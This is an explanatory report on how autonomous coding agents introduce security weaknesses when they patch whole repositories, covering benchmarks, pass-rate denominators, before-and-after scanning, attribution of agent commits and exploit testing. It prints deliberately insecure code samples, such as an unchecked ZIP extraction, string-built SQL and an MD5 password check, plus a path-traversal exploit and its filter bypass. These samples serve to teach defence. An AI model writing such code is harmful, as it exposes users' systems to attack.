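# Vulnerabilities that autonomous coding agents introduce when they change whole repositories

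## Coding agents, repository changes and software weaknesses

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a software project, edit its files and run commands over many steps. A developer gives it a bug report or feature request, and the agent returns a set of edits, called a patch. A patch can do what the developer asked and still introduce a vulnerability. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens since 2024, and their rates range from under 1% of patches to most of the patches that work. Much of the variation reflects the researchers' choice of tasks and denominator rather than differences between the agents.

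### From issue to patch

A repository holds a software project's source files and a history of every change made to them. Each saved change is a commit. On the hosting site GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue, a short text describing it. Whoever writes the code then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new commits into the project's main version, and collaborators discuss it before the merge, as GitHub explains in *About pull requests*. A developer can also assign an issue to GitHub's own coding agent, which opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review.

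Suppose the issue is a request for a way to import a photo album from a ZIP archive. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions (such as Claude Code or Codex), sends the model the issue and a list of tools. The model and harness then work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a search or a shell command. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

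In a plausible run for the album importer, the model searches for "upload" to find where the project already accepts files, reads that code, writes an import function, adds a menu entry for it in a second file, and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it reads the error messages, edits again, reruns the tests, and reports that it has finished. Researchers call the full record of such a run a trajectory.

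In a short trajectory that Anthropic gives as an example, Claude Code runs a test suite, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and stops. Bigger jobs take dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and the accumulated text can exceed what the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session may be lost when this happens, which would include a security instruction that the user typed only once, at the start.

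A single call is one request to a model for code, with no tools and no exploration of the repository. The model gets a description of a function and writes the body without running it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* draws a similar contrast with inline assistants that have access only to the current file. An agent's wider access can improve or weaken security. An agent can find and use the project's existing function for checking file paths, but it can also edit that function or copy an insecure pattern from a nearby file.

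### What SWE-bench measures

The usual benchmark for this kind of work is *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. They started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix, and dropped cases that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. In each of the remaining 2,294 tasks, the model gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The repositories average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, while the human patches average 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

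SWE-bench grades patches with functional tests, which run part of the program and check the result. It counts an issue as resolved if the patch applies and the associated tests pass. These include the tests that failed before the human fix and a median of 51 others that check whether old features still work.

That method does not check for security weaknesses. A patch could fix the bug but remove a permission check, and it would still count as resolved unless the project's own tests happened to cover that check. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists many successors to SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Verified (more reliable tasks), SWE-bench Pro (longer and harder tasks) and versions for other programming languages. These better measure whether code works, but a high score on any of them is not evidence that the code is safe.

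### An importer that passes its tests

A ZIP archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the name may include folders, as in `holiday/beach.jpg`. The obvious way to write the album importer is to join that name to the folder where the album goes, and write the file there. In Java, the core of it is two lines:

```java
File out = new File(albumDir, entry.getName());
Files.copy(zip, out.toPath(), REPLACE_EXISTING);
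```

If `albumDir` is `/srv/app/albums/42`, the beach photo goes to `/srv/app/albums/42/holiday/beach.jpg`, as it should. The tests, which import an ordinary archive and an empty one, pass.

Now someone uploads an archive with an entry named `../../start.sh`. In a path, `..` means "go up one folder", so the program writes to `/srv/app/start.sh`, outside the albums folder altogether. If the server runs that script when it restarts, it runs the attacker's code. Java's standard ZIP library does not check entry names for this, according to Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal*, so the programmer has to. The remedy is to work out where the path really leads and refuse the entry unless that place is inside the destination:

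```java
String root = albumDir.getCanonicalPath() + File.separator;
if (!out.getCanonicalPath().startsWith(root))
    throw new ZipException("entry leaves the album folder");
```

It is easy to write a path check that is only partly correct. MITRE's *CWE-22* includes an example in which the code checks only whether the user-supplied path begins with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes this check but points to a file outside that directory. Album importers with no check, a bad check or a good check all behave identically on an ordinary holiday album, so a functional test that uses only ordinary albums cannot distinguish them.

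Human programmers often make the mistake that the security company Snyk (2018) named Zip Slip, which lets a malicious archive write files outside the folder it is extracted to. Snyk counted thousands of affected projects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a document importer with this flaw to explain why functional checks are not enough, and it describes an agent run that resembles this example. The model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a service that imports archives of YAML files (YAML is a text format for structured data). It read eleven files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, and wrote its own test, which it extended from 27 checks to 33 after finding a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four of their security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the YAML parser's default settings, which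 allow an uploaded file to specify which Java classes the program creates, and its own tests evidently did not include a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe constructor and passed both sets of tests.

MITRE maintains two catalogues of security problems. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, including the path problem above, which is CWE-22. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records specific vulnerabilities in specific products. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as an actual instance that someone can exploit, so one CWE entry can apply to many CVE records. MITRE shares the job of assigning CVE numbers with authorised organisations around the world, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*.

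Code that an agent writes in an experiment normally gets no CVE number, because nobody releases it. Benchmark builders take tasks from CVE records, and researchers use CWE numbers to label the weaknesses they find, whether by static analysis (searching the code without running it) or by attacking the running program.

### Compared with what?

Asking whether agents introduce vulnerabilities invites at least three different comparisons, and people often run them together.

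A fair comparison between an agent and a single model call gives one model the same task with and without tools, and grades both answers in the same way. Comparing figures from separate studies does not do this. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot completed in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable. It did not test whether the programs worked, and it left aside weaknesses that depend on other files. The difference between that 40% and a newer figure for agents would not establish a trend, because the tasks have changed along with the tools. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average change of 19.6 lines in the Copilot scenarios and 175 lines in its own benchmark for agents, and longer changes leave more room for mistakes, whether a person or a model writes them.

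Comparing coding agents with human programmers requires human results on the same tasks, which benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities cannot supply. Zhao and colleagues collected 186 features that a programmer had first written insecurely and later repaired. They required the original version of each feature to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, so the original programmers score zero on security and any agent that gets even one task right beats them. An agent's score on such a benchmark, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether agents write safer code than people. Testing that would require giving the same requests to new programmers who did not know the features' history.

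Identifying the weaknesses an agent introduced requires comparing the repository before and after its patch. If the photo site already had a ZIP importer for contacts with the same weakness, a scan after the agent's work would find two cases of CWE-22, only one of which the agent introduced. A patch can also remove a weakness, or move an old one to a new file where a scanner counts it as new. Benchmarks often avoid this problem by deleting a piece of code from the repository (a masked region) and asking the agent to write it again. The deletion removes the old weakness, so if it is there afterwards, the agent reintroduced it.

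### Pass rates and denominators

Where researchers have both functional and security tests, two rates describe the results. The functional pass rate is the share of all tasks whose solution passes the functional tests. The secure pass rate is the share of all tasks whose solution passes both the functional and the security tests. With $N$ tasks, $W$ working solutions and $S$ solutions that are working and secure,

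$$\text{functional pass rate} = \frac{W}{N}, \qquad \text{secure pass rate} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

The remaining $W - S$ solutions pass the functional tests but fail a security test. These are the dangerous ones, because a developer who tries the feature will find that it works.

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and returns a patch for 90 of them. Of those patches, 60 work, but only 15 of the 60 are also secure. The functional pass rate is therefore 60% and the secure pass rate 15%. The vulnerability rate depends on the denominator, because the 45 working but vulnerable patches are 45% of all tasks, 50% of returned patches and 75% of working patches.

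| Divide the 45 by | Result |
|---|---|
| all 100 tasks | 45% |
| all 90 patches | 50% |
| the 60 working patches | 75% |

All three figures are correct. The 75% matters most to a developer who merges whatever passes the tests, while a manager can use the 45% to see how many of 100 requests produce a working feature with a vulnerability. If 10 of the 30 broken patches also fail the security tests, counting every insecure patch gives 55 out of 90, or 61%. Subtracting the secure pass rate from 100% gives 85%, but this should not be called a vulnerability rate because it includes 40 tasks with no working code.

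The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, one agent produces 60 working patches, 15 of them secure, and a second produces 80, 20 of them secure. The second agent has a higher secure pass rate (20% against 15%), but it also produces more patches that work but are vulnerable (60 against 45). The vulnerable share of working patches is 75% for both agents.

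Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern. With SWE-agent, a harness from academic researchers, Claude 4 Sonnet had a functional pass rate of 57.0% and a secure pass rate of 11.8%, compared with 18.3% and 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's secure pass rate was nearly twice as high, but 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable, against about 64% of Gemini's. Part of the reason could be that the two models solved different tasks, and the tasks that only the stronger model can solve may be harder to solve safely.

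Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on only the tasks that all four had solved. Averaged over three harnesses, 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions to these tasks were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This comparison is more even, but it uses few tasks. With Claude Code as the harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only about 24 of the 186 tasks, so the shared set can be no larger than that, and a single task shifts the rate by at least four percentage points.

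The papers also use the same label for different measures. Zhao and colleagues use "SecPass" for the secure pass rate, which requires passing both the functional and the security tests. Wu and colleagues use it for the share of tasks that pass the security tests, whether or not they pass the functional tests, and call the joint rate "Func∧Sec". The two rates can differ widely because code that does nothing gives an attacker nothing to exploit. In the invented example, 20 of the 30 broken patches pass the security tests, so the first agent's "SecPass" is 15% by Zhao and colleagues' definition and 35% by Wu and colleagues' definition.

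## How a new weakness is detected and attributed to an agent's change

To show that an agent introduced a weakness, a researcher needs evidence that the weakness exists, that it was absent before the change, and that an agent wrote the change. In a benchmark, researchers know who wrote the change because they ran the agent themselves, but in public projects authorship can be the hardest part to establish. Evidence of the weakness usually comes from static analysis or an exploit. In the largest comparison described below, these two methods disagreed on more than a third of the code.

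### The before-and-after scan

A static analysis tool reports findings, each with a rule, a line number and a message. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that Semgrep looks for patterns in code, while CodeQL also follows data from one function to another. Researchers run the tool twice to separate new problems from old ones.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) compared files before and after about 302,600 commits that carried signs of AI tools. For each file $f$ that a commit changed, they ran the same tools on the version at the parent commit (the one just before) and the version at the commit itself. This gave them a set of findings before the change, $I_f^-$, and a set after it, $I_f^+$. They took the set of changed lines, $\Delta_f$, from Git's comparison of the two versions.

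They then match findings across the two sets. Two findings match if they have the same rule and message and sit at the same or a nearby line. A finding that appears only afterwards counts as introduced if it also lies on a changed line:

$$\text{introduced}_f = \{\, i \in I_f^+ : i \text{ has no match in } I_f^- \text{ and } \mathrm{line}(i) \in \Delta_f \,\}$$

A finding in $I_f^-$ with no match afterwards counts as fixed.

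Suppose an agent adds a search function to a Python file on the photo site. The `+` signs mark the lines it added:

```diff
  def thumbnail(path):
      subprocess.run("convert " + path + " small.png", shell=True)

+ def search(db, title):
+     return db.execute("SELECT * FROM albums WHERE title = '" + title + "'")
+
  def load_settings(text):
      return yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
```

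In this example, the first line shown is line 8 of the file. The tool reports three problems in the new version: a shell command built from a variable, a database query built from a variable, and the unsafe YAML setting.

| Finding | Line before | Line after | Match? | On a changed line? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 9 | 9 | yes | no | old |
| YAML setting | 12 | 15 | yes | no | old, moved |
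| Database query | none | 12 | no | yes | introduced |

Comparing line numbers alone would misclassify both findings. It would treat the new database query as an old problem because line 12 has a finding in both versions, and the YAML setting as a new one because it is now on line 15.

The changed-line condition provides a second check. If the agent had inserted 300 lines instead of three, the YAML finding might have moved too far to match, but it would still be on a line the agent hadn't changed, so it would not count as introduced. The rule for fixes has no such condition, so the same finding could be counted as fixed while it is still there. Because some messages quote a name from the code, renaming a variable on a faulty line could also make an old finding look new.

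Two of the researchers checked 99 findings by hand and judged 85.9% of them to be real issues. Most findings in this dataset concern maintainability, so the figure for security findings alone could differ. The paper also reports 100% recall, but the sample contained only code that the tools had already flagged, so this figure doesn't show whether they missed weaknesses elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues count some weaknesses as real security issues even though an attacker can't currently exploit them. In one of their examples, a commit by GitHub Copilot runs a fixed system command with the option `shell=True`. An attacker can't alter the fixed command, but the option would become dangerous if a later change put user input into the command.

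Other researchers have varied the method. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, scan every changed file before and after each commit, whether an agent or a person made it, and use a second tool to find known vulnerabilities in the outside packages a project uses. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, keeps findings anywhere in a modified file, not only on the changed lines. One rule, about how a project's build automation refers to other people's scripts, accounts for 33% of its findings. Liu and colleagues' method would not report those findings, because it scans only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript source files and skips configuration. Such differences make counts from different scans hard to compare.

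### Weaknesses that the scan misses

An agent can introduce a vulnerability even if every line it writes is correct, for example by adding a page for deleting albums without checking that the user owns the album. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, found that rule-based analysis worked for bugs with a recurring code pattern, such as joining user input to a file path without checking the result. It was less effective where correctness depends on who is allowed to do what, because the vulnerable code looks just like correct code unless someone specifies the intended permissions. If a project has a named function for checking permissions, a rule can look for pages that never call it, but someone has to write that rule for that project.

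An edit in one file can also make an old flaw in another file reachable. Suppose that only the server's own code has ever called `thumbnail`, always with file names that the server generated. The agent then adds a page in a second file that calls `thumbnail` with a name typed by the user. This patch creates a vulnerability, because an attacker can now put a shell command in the name. But the new line contains no dangerous operation, and the commit doesn't include the file where `thumbnail` runs its own shell command. Even a tool that traces data across files would typically report the problem in that file, on an unchanged line, and Liu and colleagues' rule would discard the report. Deleting a check causes a similar problem, because a tool cannot report a finding on a line that no longer exists.

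*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collected 15 CVEs in Python projects where the vulnerability built up over several commits, 21 to 1,342 days apart. The scanners Semgrep and Bandit gave a relevant warning at one of the responsible commits in only two cases (13%). They did so in four cases (27%) when run on the complete code just before the fix. One of the two early warnings was about a hardcoded password-like key, but the serious problem was that more than 200 entry points had no permission check.

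These percentages do not apply to vulnerabilities in general. Majumdar kept only cases in which each commit looked harmless on its own, which made a low detection rate likely, and did not test CodeQL, which analyses data flow in more depth. The cases do show that a patch can complete a critical vulnerability without producing any new findings.

### Evidence that an agent wrote the change

Git stores an author name, an email address and a message with every commit, and whoever makes the commit can write anything in those fields. Many agents identify themselves there, either by committing under their own account or by adding a trailer, a line at the end of the message such as `Co-authored-by: Claude`. Liu and colleagues use accounts, names, email addresses and trailers to identify agent commits. They checked 99 commits by hand, and all 99 had the right label. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked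 Tests?* (2026) reports 500 correct out of 500 for a similar search.

Other searches have done worse. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and labelled samples of each kind of trace by hand. The ranges below cover data from October 2025 and April 2026.

| Sign | Correct in hand-checked samples | What it supports |
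|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account is the author | 100% | An agent took part in this commit |
| Trailer or set phrase in the message | 75–90.5% | An agent took part, perhaps with a person |
| Tool's name added to a developer's name | 79–87% | The developer used the tool for this commit |
| Agent configuration file in the project | 92% | Someone prepared the project for an agent |

Attribution depends heavily on the search terms. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched for agents in the commits cited by GitHub's security advisories and found matches for 498 advisories. They discarded 29 because two human contributors share the name of the coding agent Devin. Even a correct match does not show how much of the code the agent wrote, so Segal and colleagues use the term "direct attribution" and avoid "verified".

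Configuration files are much weaker evidence. A file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which gives instructions to Claude Code, shows that somebody expected to use the tool. Khosravani and Mockus found at least one commit signed by Claude in 63.6% of 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which covers five tools, reports a corresponding figure of 72% (3,392 of 4,738 projects). People also commit to such projects, so it would be a mistake to attribute every new weakness in them to an agent.

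An agent's account is the most reliable sign that it wrote a commit, but searching by account finds the fewest commits. For Claude Code, this search found 28,154 commits, 3.3% of the 850,157 that Khosravani and Mockus found by searching commit messages as well. Counts also depend on whether researchers look at pull requests or commits. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests identified by accounts, labels that agent platforms attach, and commit data. OpenAI's Codex has 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 recognisable commits in Khosravani and Mockus's data, while Claude Code has 5,137 pull requests and hundreds of thousands of commits. One reason for the difference is the squash merge, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one and can drop the trailers that identify the agent.

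A scan of pull requests and a scan of commits may cover different agents and different kinds of work. For Devin, which appears in both kinds of data, new features make up 45% of classified pull requests but 21% of classified commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A difference in vulnerability rates between two such scans could therefore come entirely from the difference in tasks.

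A missing signature is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line and Cursor lets them turn it off. They also cite a check of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled as human, 5.0% of which contained explicit agent identifiers. To test whether agent commits could be identified without signatures, they removed the signatures and trained detectors on the remaining content. About 6% of the test commits had originally carried an agent's signature, as had only 33% of the commits that the best detector flagged. The detectors relied mostly on long messages and large changes, and little on the code itself.

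Unsigned agent commits matter most in comparisons with human programmers. Liu and colleagues declined to make this comparison because they could not assemble a reliable human-only group, whereas Xia and Miller make it and accept the risk that their human group includes some agent commits. If unsigned agent commits resemble signed ones, including them in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are. But developers who remove signatures may also use agents differently, so the size and even the direction of the error are uncertain.

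### Testing with exploits

A proof-of-concept exploit is an input or script that triggers a specific vulnerability. For the album importer from the previous section, it could be an archive with an entry named `../../start.sh`, plus a check for whether importing it creates a file outside the albums folder. If it does, the code is vulnerable and the scanner's warning was not a false alarm.

The exploit needs testing first. It has to succeed on the version of the project known to be vulnerable, because otherwise its failure on an agent's code might only mean that the exploit is broken. It also has to fail on the fixed version, because success there would mean that it depends on something other than the vulnerability.

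A failed exploit does not prove that code is safe. Suppose the agent's importer deletes every `../` from the entry name. The attack above then writes a harmless `start.sh` into the album folder, and the code passes. But deleting each `../` from an entry named `....//....//start.sh` leaves `../../start.sh`, and the attack works again. The exploit also doesn't test for other kinds of weaknesses in the same code.

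### The construction of CASE-Bench

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied these rules in *A.S.E 2.0* to build CASE-Bench, a benchmark designed mainly to test how the project code shown to a model affects the security of the code it writes. Ten security specialists started with 1,236 vulnerability records. After excluding some, such as those whose fixes touched more than ten files, they had 488 left and chose 236 to rebuild. Rebuilding each old project version took several hours of work. The most common obstacles were old code that would not build (41 cases), exploits that did not work (30) and vulnerable code with no coherent region to remove (21). The final benchmark has 145 tasks from 144 CVEs in 51 projects, covering 28 CWE types and seven programming languages.

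In each task, the researchers go back to the last vulnerable version and mask the region that the historical fix changed, which has a median length of 10 lines. The model gets a description of what the missing code should do that mentions no attack or defence. The researchers build its answer, run functional tests and, if those pass, replay the exploit. They look for an observable effect, such as a memory error or an action the user had no right to take, so a solution that differs from the historical fix can still count as secure.

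They checked every task in several ways before using it:

| Code in the masked region | Required result | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code | Tests pass, exploit succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| Historical fix | Tests pass, exploit fails | 145 of 145 |
| A reviewer's own secure version | Tests pass, exploit fails | 143 of 145 |
| Code that refuses every request | Tests fail | 145 of 145 |

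The reviewer wrote the third version before seeing the historical fix. It guards against tests that accept only one solution. It also guards against tasks that nobody could solve without editing other files, which was a real possibility because the original fix changed several files in 51 of the tasks. The fourth check deals with code that is safe because it does nothing. Six tasks failed it at first, and the researchers had to strengthen their functional tests.

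A task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, shows why security tests need to be paired with functional tests. In the vulnerable version, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The flaw is a missing permission check, so a scanner has no line of code to flag. The exploit amends a record from an account that can log in but lacks the required permission. Code that checks only for a login therefore fails the security test. Code that requires administrator rights fails the functional tests, which include an ordinary clinician making a legitimate amendment.

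### Static analysis and exploits on the same code

Yu and colleagues also ran static analysis on CASE-Bench with CodeQL and Joern, a similar tool. They chose queries to suit the weakness in each task and counted only alarms that involved the rewritten region, so conditions were more favorable to the scanners than they would be on an ordinary patch. The comparison covers 28,984 pieces of code that passed the functional tests. Six models wrote this code, mostly from a prompt with selected project code attached, and these were not full agent runs.

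| | Exploit fails | Exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Exploits and static analysis gave different results for 10,679 pieces of code (36.8%). Of these, 8,778 were broken only by the exploit and 1,901 were flagged only by static analysis. When static analysis raised an alarm, the exploit worked 87% of the time (precision), but static analysis flagged only 60% of the code that the exploit broke (recall). The weaknesses it missed included off-by-one errors in bounds checks. The exploits showed 76% of the working code to be vulnerable, while static analysis flagged 52%. If these two figures appeared in separate papers, a reader might attribute the difference to the models rather than the detection methods.

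The precision of .87 would not carry over to public projects, because it depends on how common vulnerable code is. Static analysis also flagged 27% of the code that resisted the exploit. If the same error rates held for a hypothetical 1,000 patches, 50 of them vulnerable, the tools would flag 30 of the 50 and about 256 of the other 950, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Real false-alarm rates on ordinary patches should be lower, since most patches contain nothing that resembles a security-sensitive operation. Some studies count a finding only when most of several scanners report it, which can cut false alarms but cannot detect a weakness that all of them miss.

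The detection method also affected which approach looked best. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of selecting project code to show the model, once by static analysis and once by exploits. The correlation between the rankings was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so they ordered roughly one pair in five differently. Static analysis favoured some selection methods whose resulting code contained defensive patterns that did not stop the attack.

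The exploits also missed some vulnerable code. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of each exploit, for instance with the malicious input encoded differently, and these broke 7.3% of the code that had survived the original. If that rate held across a whole benchmark, a secure pass rate of 20% would fall to about 18.5%, and more variants could lower it further.

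## Security scans of patches written for real GitHub issues

SWE-bench grades patches only on whether they work, but teams on its leaderboard often publish their patches, so other researchers can scan them for new security weaknesses. Most of the tasks are unrelated to security, so these scans give an estimate of how often agents introduce weaknesses during routine maintenance.

*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) reports scans of patches from three agents, one model without tools, and the projects' own developers. A later revision added SWE-agent, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano, and a manual check of the findings, which lowered most of the counts.

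### Three scanners and a vote

Sajadi and colleagues used the agents' published patches for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. Two of the agents, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote patches for the same issues and for about 19,000 more from SWE-bench's training set, which covers 37 other projects. They estimated that running an agent on the training set would have cost over $13,000.

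In a single call, Llama received the issue and the exact files that the developers had changed, and returned complete new versions of those files. An agent has to find the right files itself. Llama and OpenHands also differ in model and output format, as well as in the information they received, so a difference in their results would not show how tools affect security.

The researchers scanned the code before and after each patch with CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. To reduce false alarms, they kept a finding only if at least two of the three tools flagged it in the same file. If an agent added the `search` function from the previous section, the finding would be kept, because Semgrep and Bandit can both detect a database query built from a variable. If user input passes through several functions before it reaches the database, CodeQL may be the only tool that detects the problem, and the finding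 would then be discarded.

They then checked every surviving finding by hand, but did not test any by attacking the running program. A "confirmed" vulnerability in this study is new insecure code that two tools flagged and a person accepted.

The vote has a large effect on the comparison with developers. The 2025 version of the paper gives the number of alerts from each tool on the combined training and test sets:

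| Patches by | Semgrep | CodeQL | Bandit | Files kept by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 323 | 62 | 1,055 | 185 |
| Developers | 9 | 41 | 1,348 | 17 |

Llama's patches triggered 36 times as many Semgrep alerts as the developers' patches, but only 1.5 times as many CodeQL alerts, and fewer Bandit alerts. Some of the developers' Bandit alerts may come from tests, because Bandit flags Python's `assert` statement, which tests use constantly, and every developer patch in SWE-bench comes with changes to the tests.

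The manual check confirmed 135 vulnerabilities in Llama's patches and 12 in the developers' across the combined sets, a ratio of about 11 to 1. To check the vote, Sajadi and colleagues examined 60 discarded warnings, 20 from each tool. Six identified insecure code that a patch had added, four of them in developers' patches. They warn that this sample is too small to estimate how much the vote misses. But the developers' patches had well over 1,000 discarded warnings in the 2025 version. If 1% of those were real, the developers' count would more than double, while Llama's would rise by less than a tenth, so the ratio is sensitive to even a small share of missed vulnerabilities.

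The developers also had an advantage in this comparison, because maintainers had reviewed and merged their patches, while no one had reviewed the patches from agents and models.

### Results on the 2,294 test issues

All seven sources of patches can be compared on the test set. The table counts issues with at least one confirmed vulnerability.

| Patches by | How they worked | Issues affected | Share of 2,294 issues |
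|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | agent | 11 | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.3 | single call | 8 | 0.35% |
| SWE-agent | agent | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover | agent | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | single call | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb | agent | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | people, with review | 2 | 0.09% |

The rates are per issue rather than per patch, and the two counts differ slightly. GPT-5.4 nano changed an average of 0.89 file types per issue and HoneyComb 0.90. Any real change involves at least one file type, so at least about a tenth of their issues must have ended without a usable patch. Dividing by actual patches would raise their rates slightly, for instance from 0.13% to about 0.15%.

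Sajadi and colleagues also do not report whether the vulnerable patches passed the SWE-bench tests, which is a more important gap. Without that information, we can calculate only an upper limit on the share of working patches that are vulnerable. OpenHands resolved 29.38% of the test issues, or about 674. If all 11 of its vulnerable patches passed the tests, they would make up 1.6% of its working patches. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.5% for AutoCodeRover and 0.4% for HoneyComb.

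With so few events, most of the differences in the table could be chance. The authors report the counts for the agents and GPT-5.4 nano without claiming a statistical difference. A rough check is to assume that an affected issue is equally likely to come from the agent or from the developers. A split at least as uneven as OpenHands's 11 to 2 would then occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as SWE-agent's 4 to 2 about 69% of the time. The OpenHands result is less surprising than 2% suggests because it is the most extreme of six possible comparisons with the developers.

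The rate for a single system also varies with the projects. Llama's patches introduced vulnerabilities for 131 issues, 8 in the test set and 123 in the training set. Those 123 are about 0.65% of the training issues, nearly twice the rate on the test set. The agents might also have done worse on the training projects, but nobody has run them there.

When human reviewers prepared SWE-bench Verified, they marked 1,160 of the 2,294 test issues for vague descriptions, faulty tests or similar problems. These issues account for all three of AutoCodeRover's findings and both of the developers', but only ten of OpenHands' 44. A vague issue may have contributed to an agent writing an SQL injection vulnerability, but the vulnerability is still real.

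### OpenHands' 44 findings

OpenHands's patches had 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 3 for AutoCodeRover, which used the same model. Most of this almost 15-fold difference comes from three issues, which accounted for 35 of the 44. The other eight affected issues had nine between them.

In the 2025 version, the three worst issues came from Django (a framework for building websites), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and Pylint (a code checker). OpenHands' patch for the Django issue was more than 500,000 lines long. Sajadi and colleagues describe cases where OpenHands rewrote large parts of the software instead of making a small, targeted change. Its vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with an average of 11 across all its patches.

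Other findings were in files that nobody would run in production. OpenHands often writes a short script to reproduce a bug, such as `reproduce.py`, and sometimes leaves it in the patch. Of the 195 findings that passed the vote in the 2025 version, 35 were in such scripts and 12 were in test files. The researchers excluded these, which left 148. The revised count after manual checking is 44.

SWE-agent's patches also contained many extra files. Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, counted files before and after applying patches from ten agents, including two versions of SWE-agent. The version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 640 files in 459 patches, and the version with GPT-4o added 578 in 434. None of the other eight agents added more than six files, and the developers added one file in 500 patches. A scan that includes these extra files will find more weaknesses,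 most of them in files that a tidy developer would delete before merging.

A developer would also be unlikely to merge a patch of half a million lines, so the number of affected issues is a better guide to practical risk than the number of findings. Sajadi and colleagues suggest limiting the size of agents' patches or having a person review unusually large ones, but they did not test whether this prevents vulnerabilities. They also cannot say whether OpenHands' greater freedom caused its higher count, because the agents differ in many other ways.

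### A database query and a password hash

One of OpenHands' vulnerable patches was for a bug in Django's form validation. A Django programmer can require names to be unique regardless of capitalization and add a sort order to that rule, as in `Lower("name").desc()`. When a user submitted a form, Django copied the sort order, `DESC`, into the part of the database query that filters records. `DESC` is not valid there, so the query failed.

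The developers' fix removes the sort order before Django builds the query:

```python
if isinstance(expr, OrderBy):
    expr = expr.expression
```

OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer, which normally builds queries safely, and assembled the SQL as text. It wrote each condition of the query like this:

```python
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")
```

It then joined the conditions into one query and sent it straight to the database. The values that users type are safe because they are sent separately from the query, and the database inserts them at each `%s` as plain data. But the code pastes the column names into the query itself, so anyone who controlled a column name might be able to change what the query does. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged this as SQL injection (CWE-89), which was enough for the vote.

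It is less clear that anyone could exploit it. Column names in a uniqueness rule normally come from the website's own source code, and `qn` is Django's usual name for a function that puts quotation marks around an identifier. An attack would work only on a website that builds such rules from user input, which would be unusual. The patch removes a protection without creating an obvious vulnerability, much like the `shell=True` example from Liu and colleagues.

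Llama's password patch is more worrying. A website should store a hash of each password, a scrambled value from which the password is hard to recover. If attackers steal the hashes, they can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Argon2, which Django already supported, is deliberately slow and memory-hungry to make guessing expensive. The issue asked for better password hashing. Llama could have upgraded the Argon2 code, but it wrote a new hasher based on SHA-256, which is designed to be fast. It also wrote a password check that uses MD5, an even older fast hash:

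```python
data = raw_password.encode('utf-8')
return hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest() == encoded_2['hash']
```

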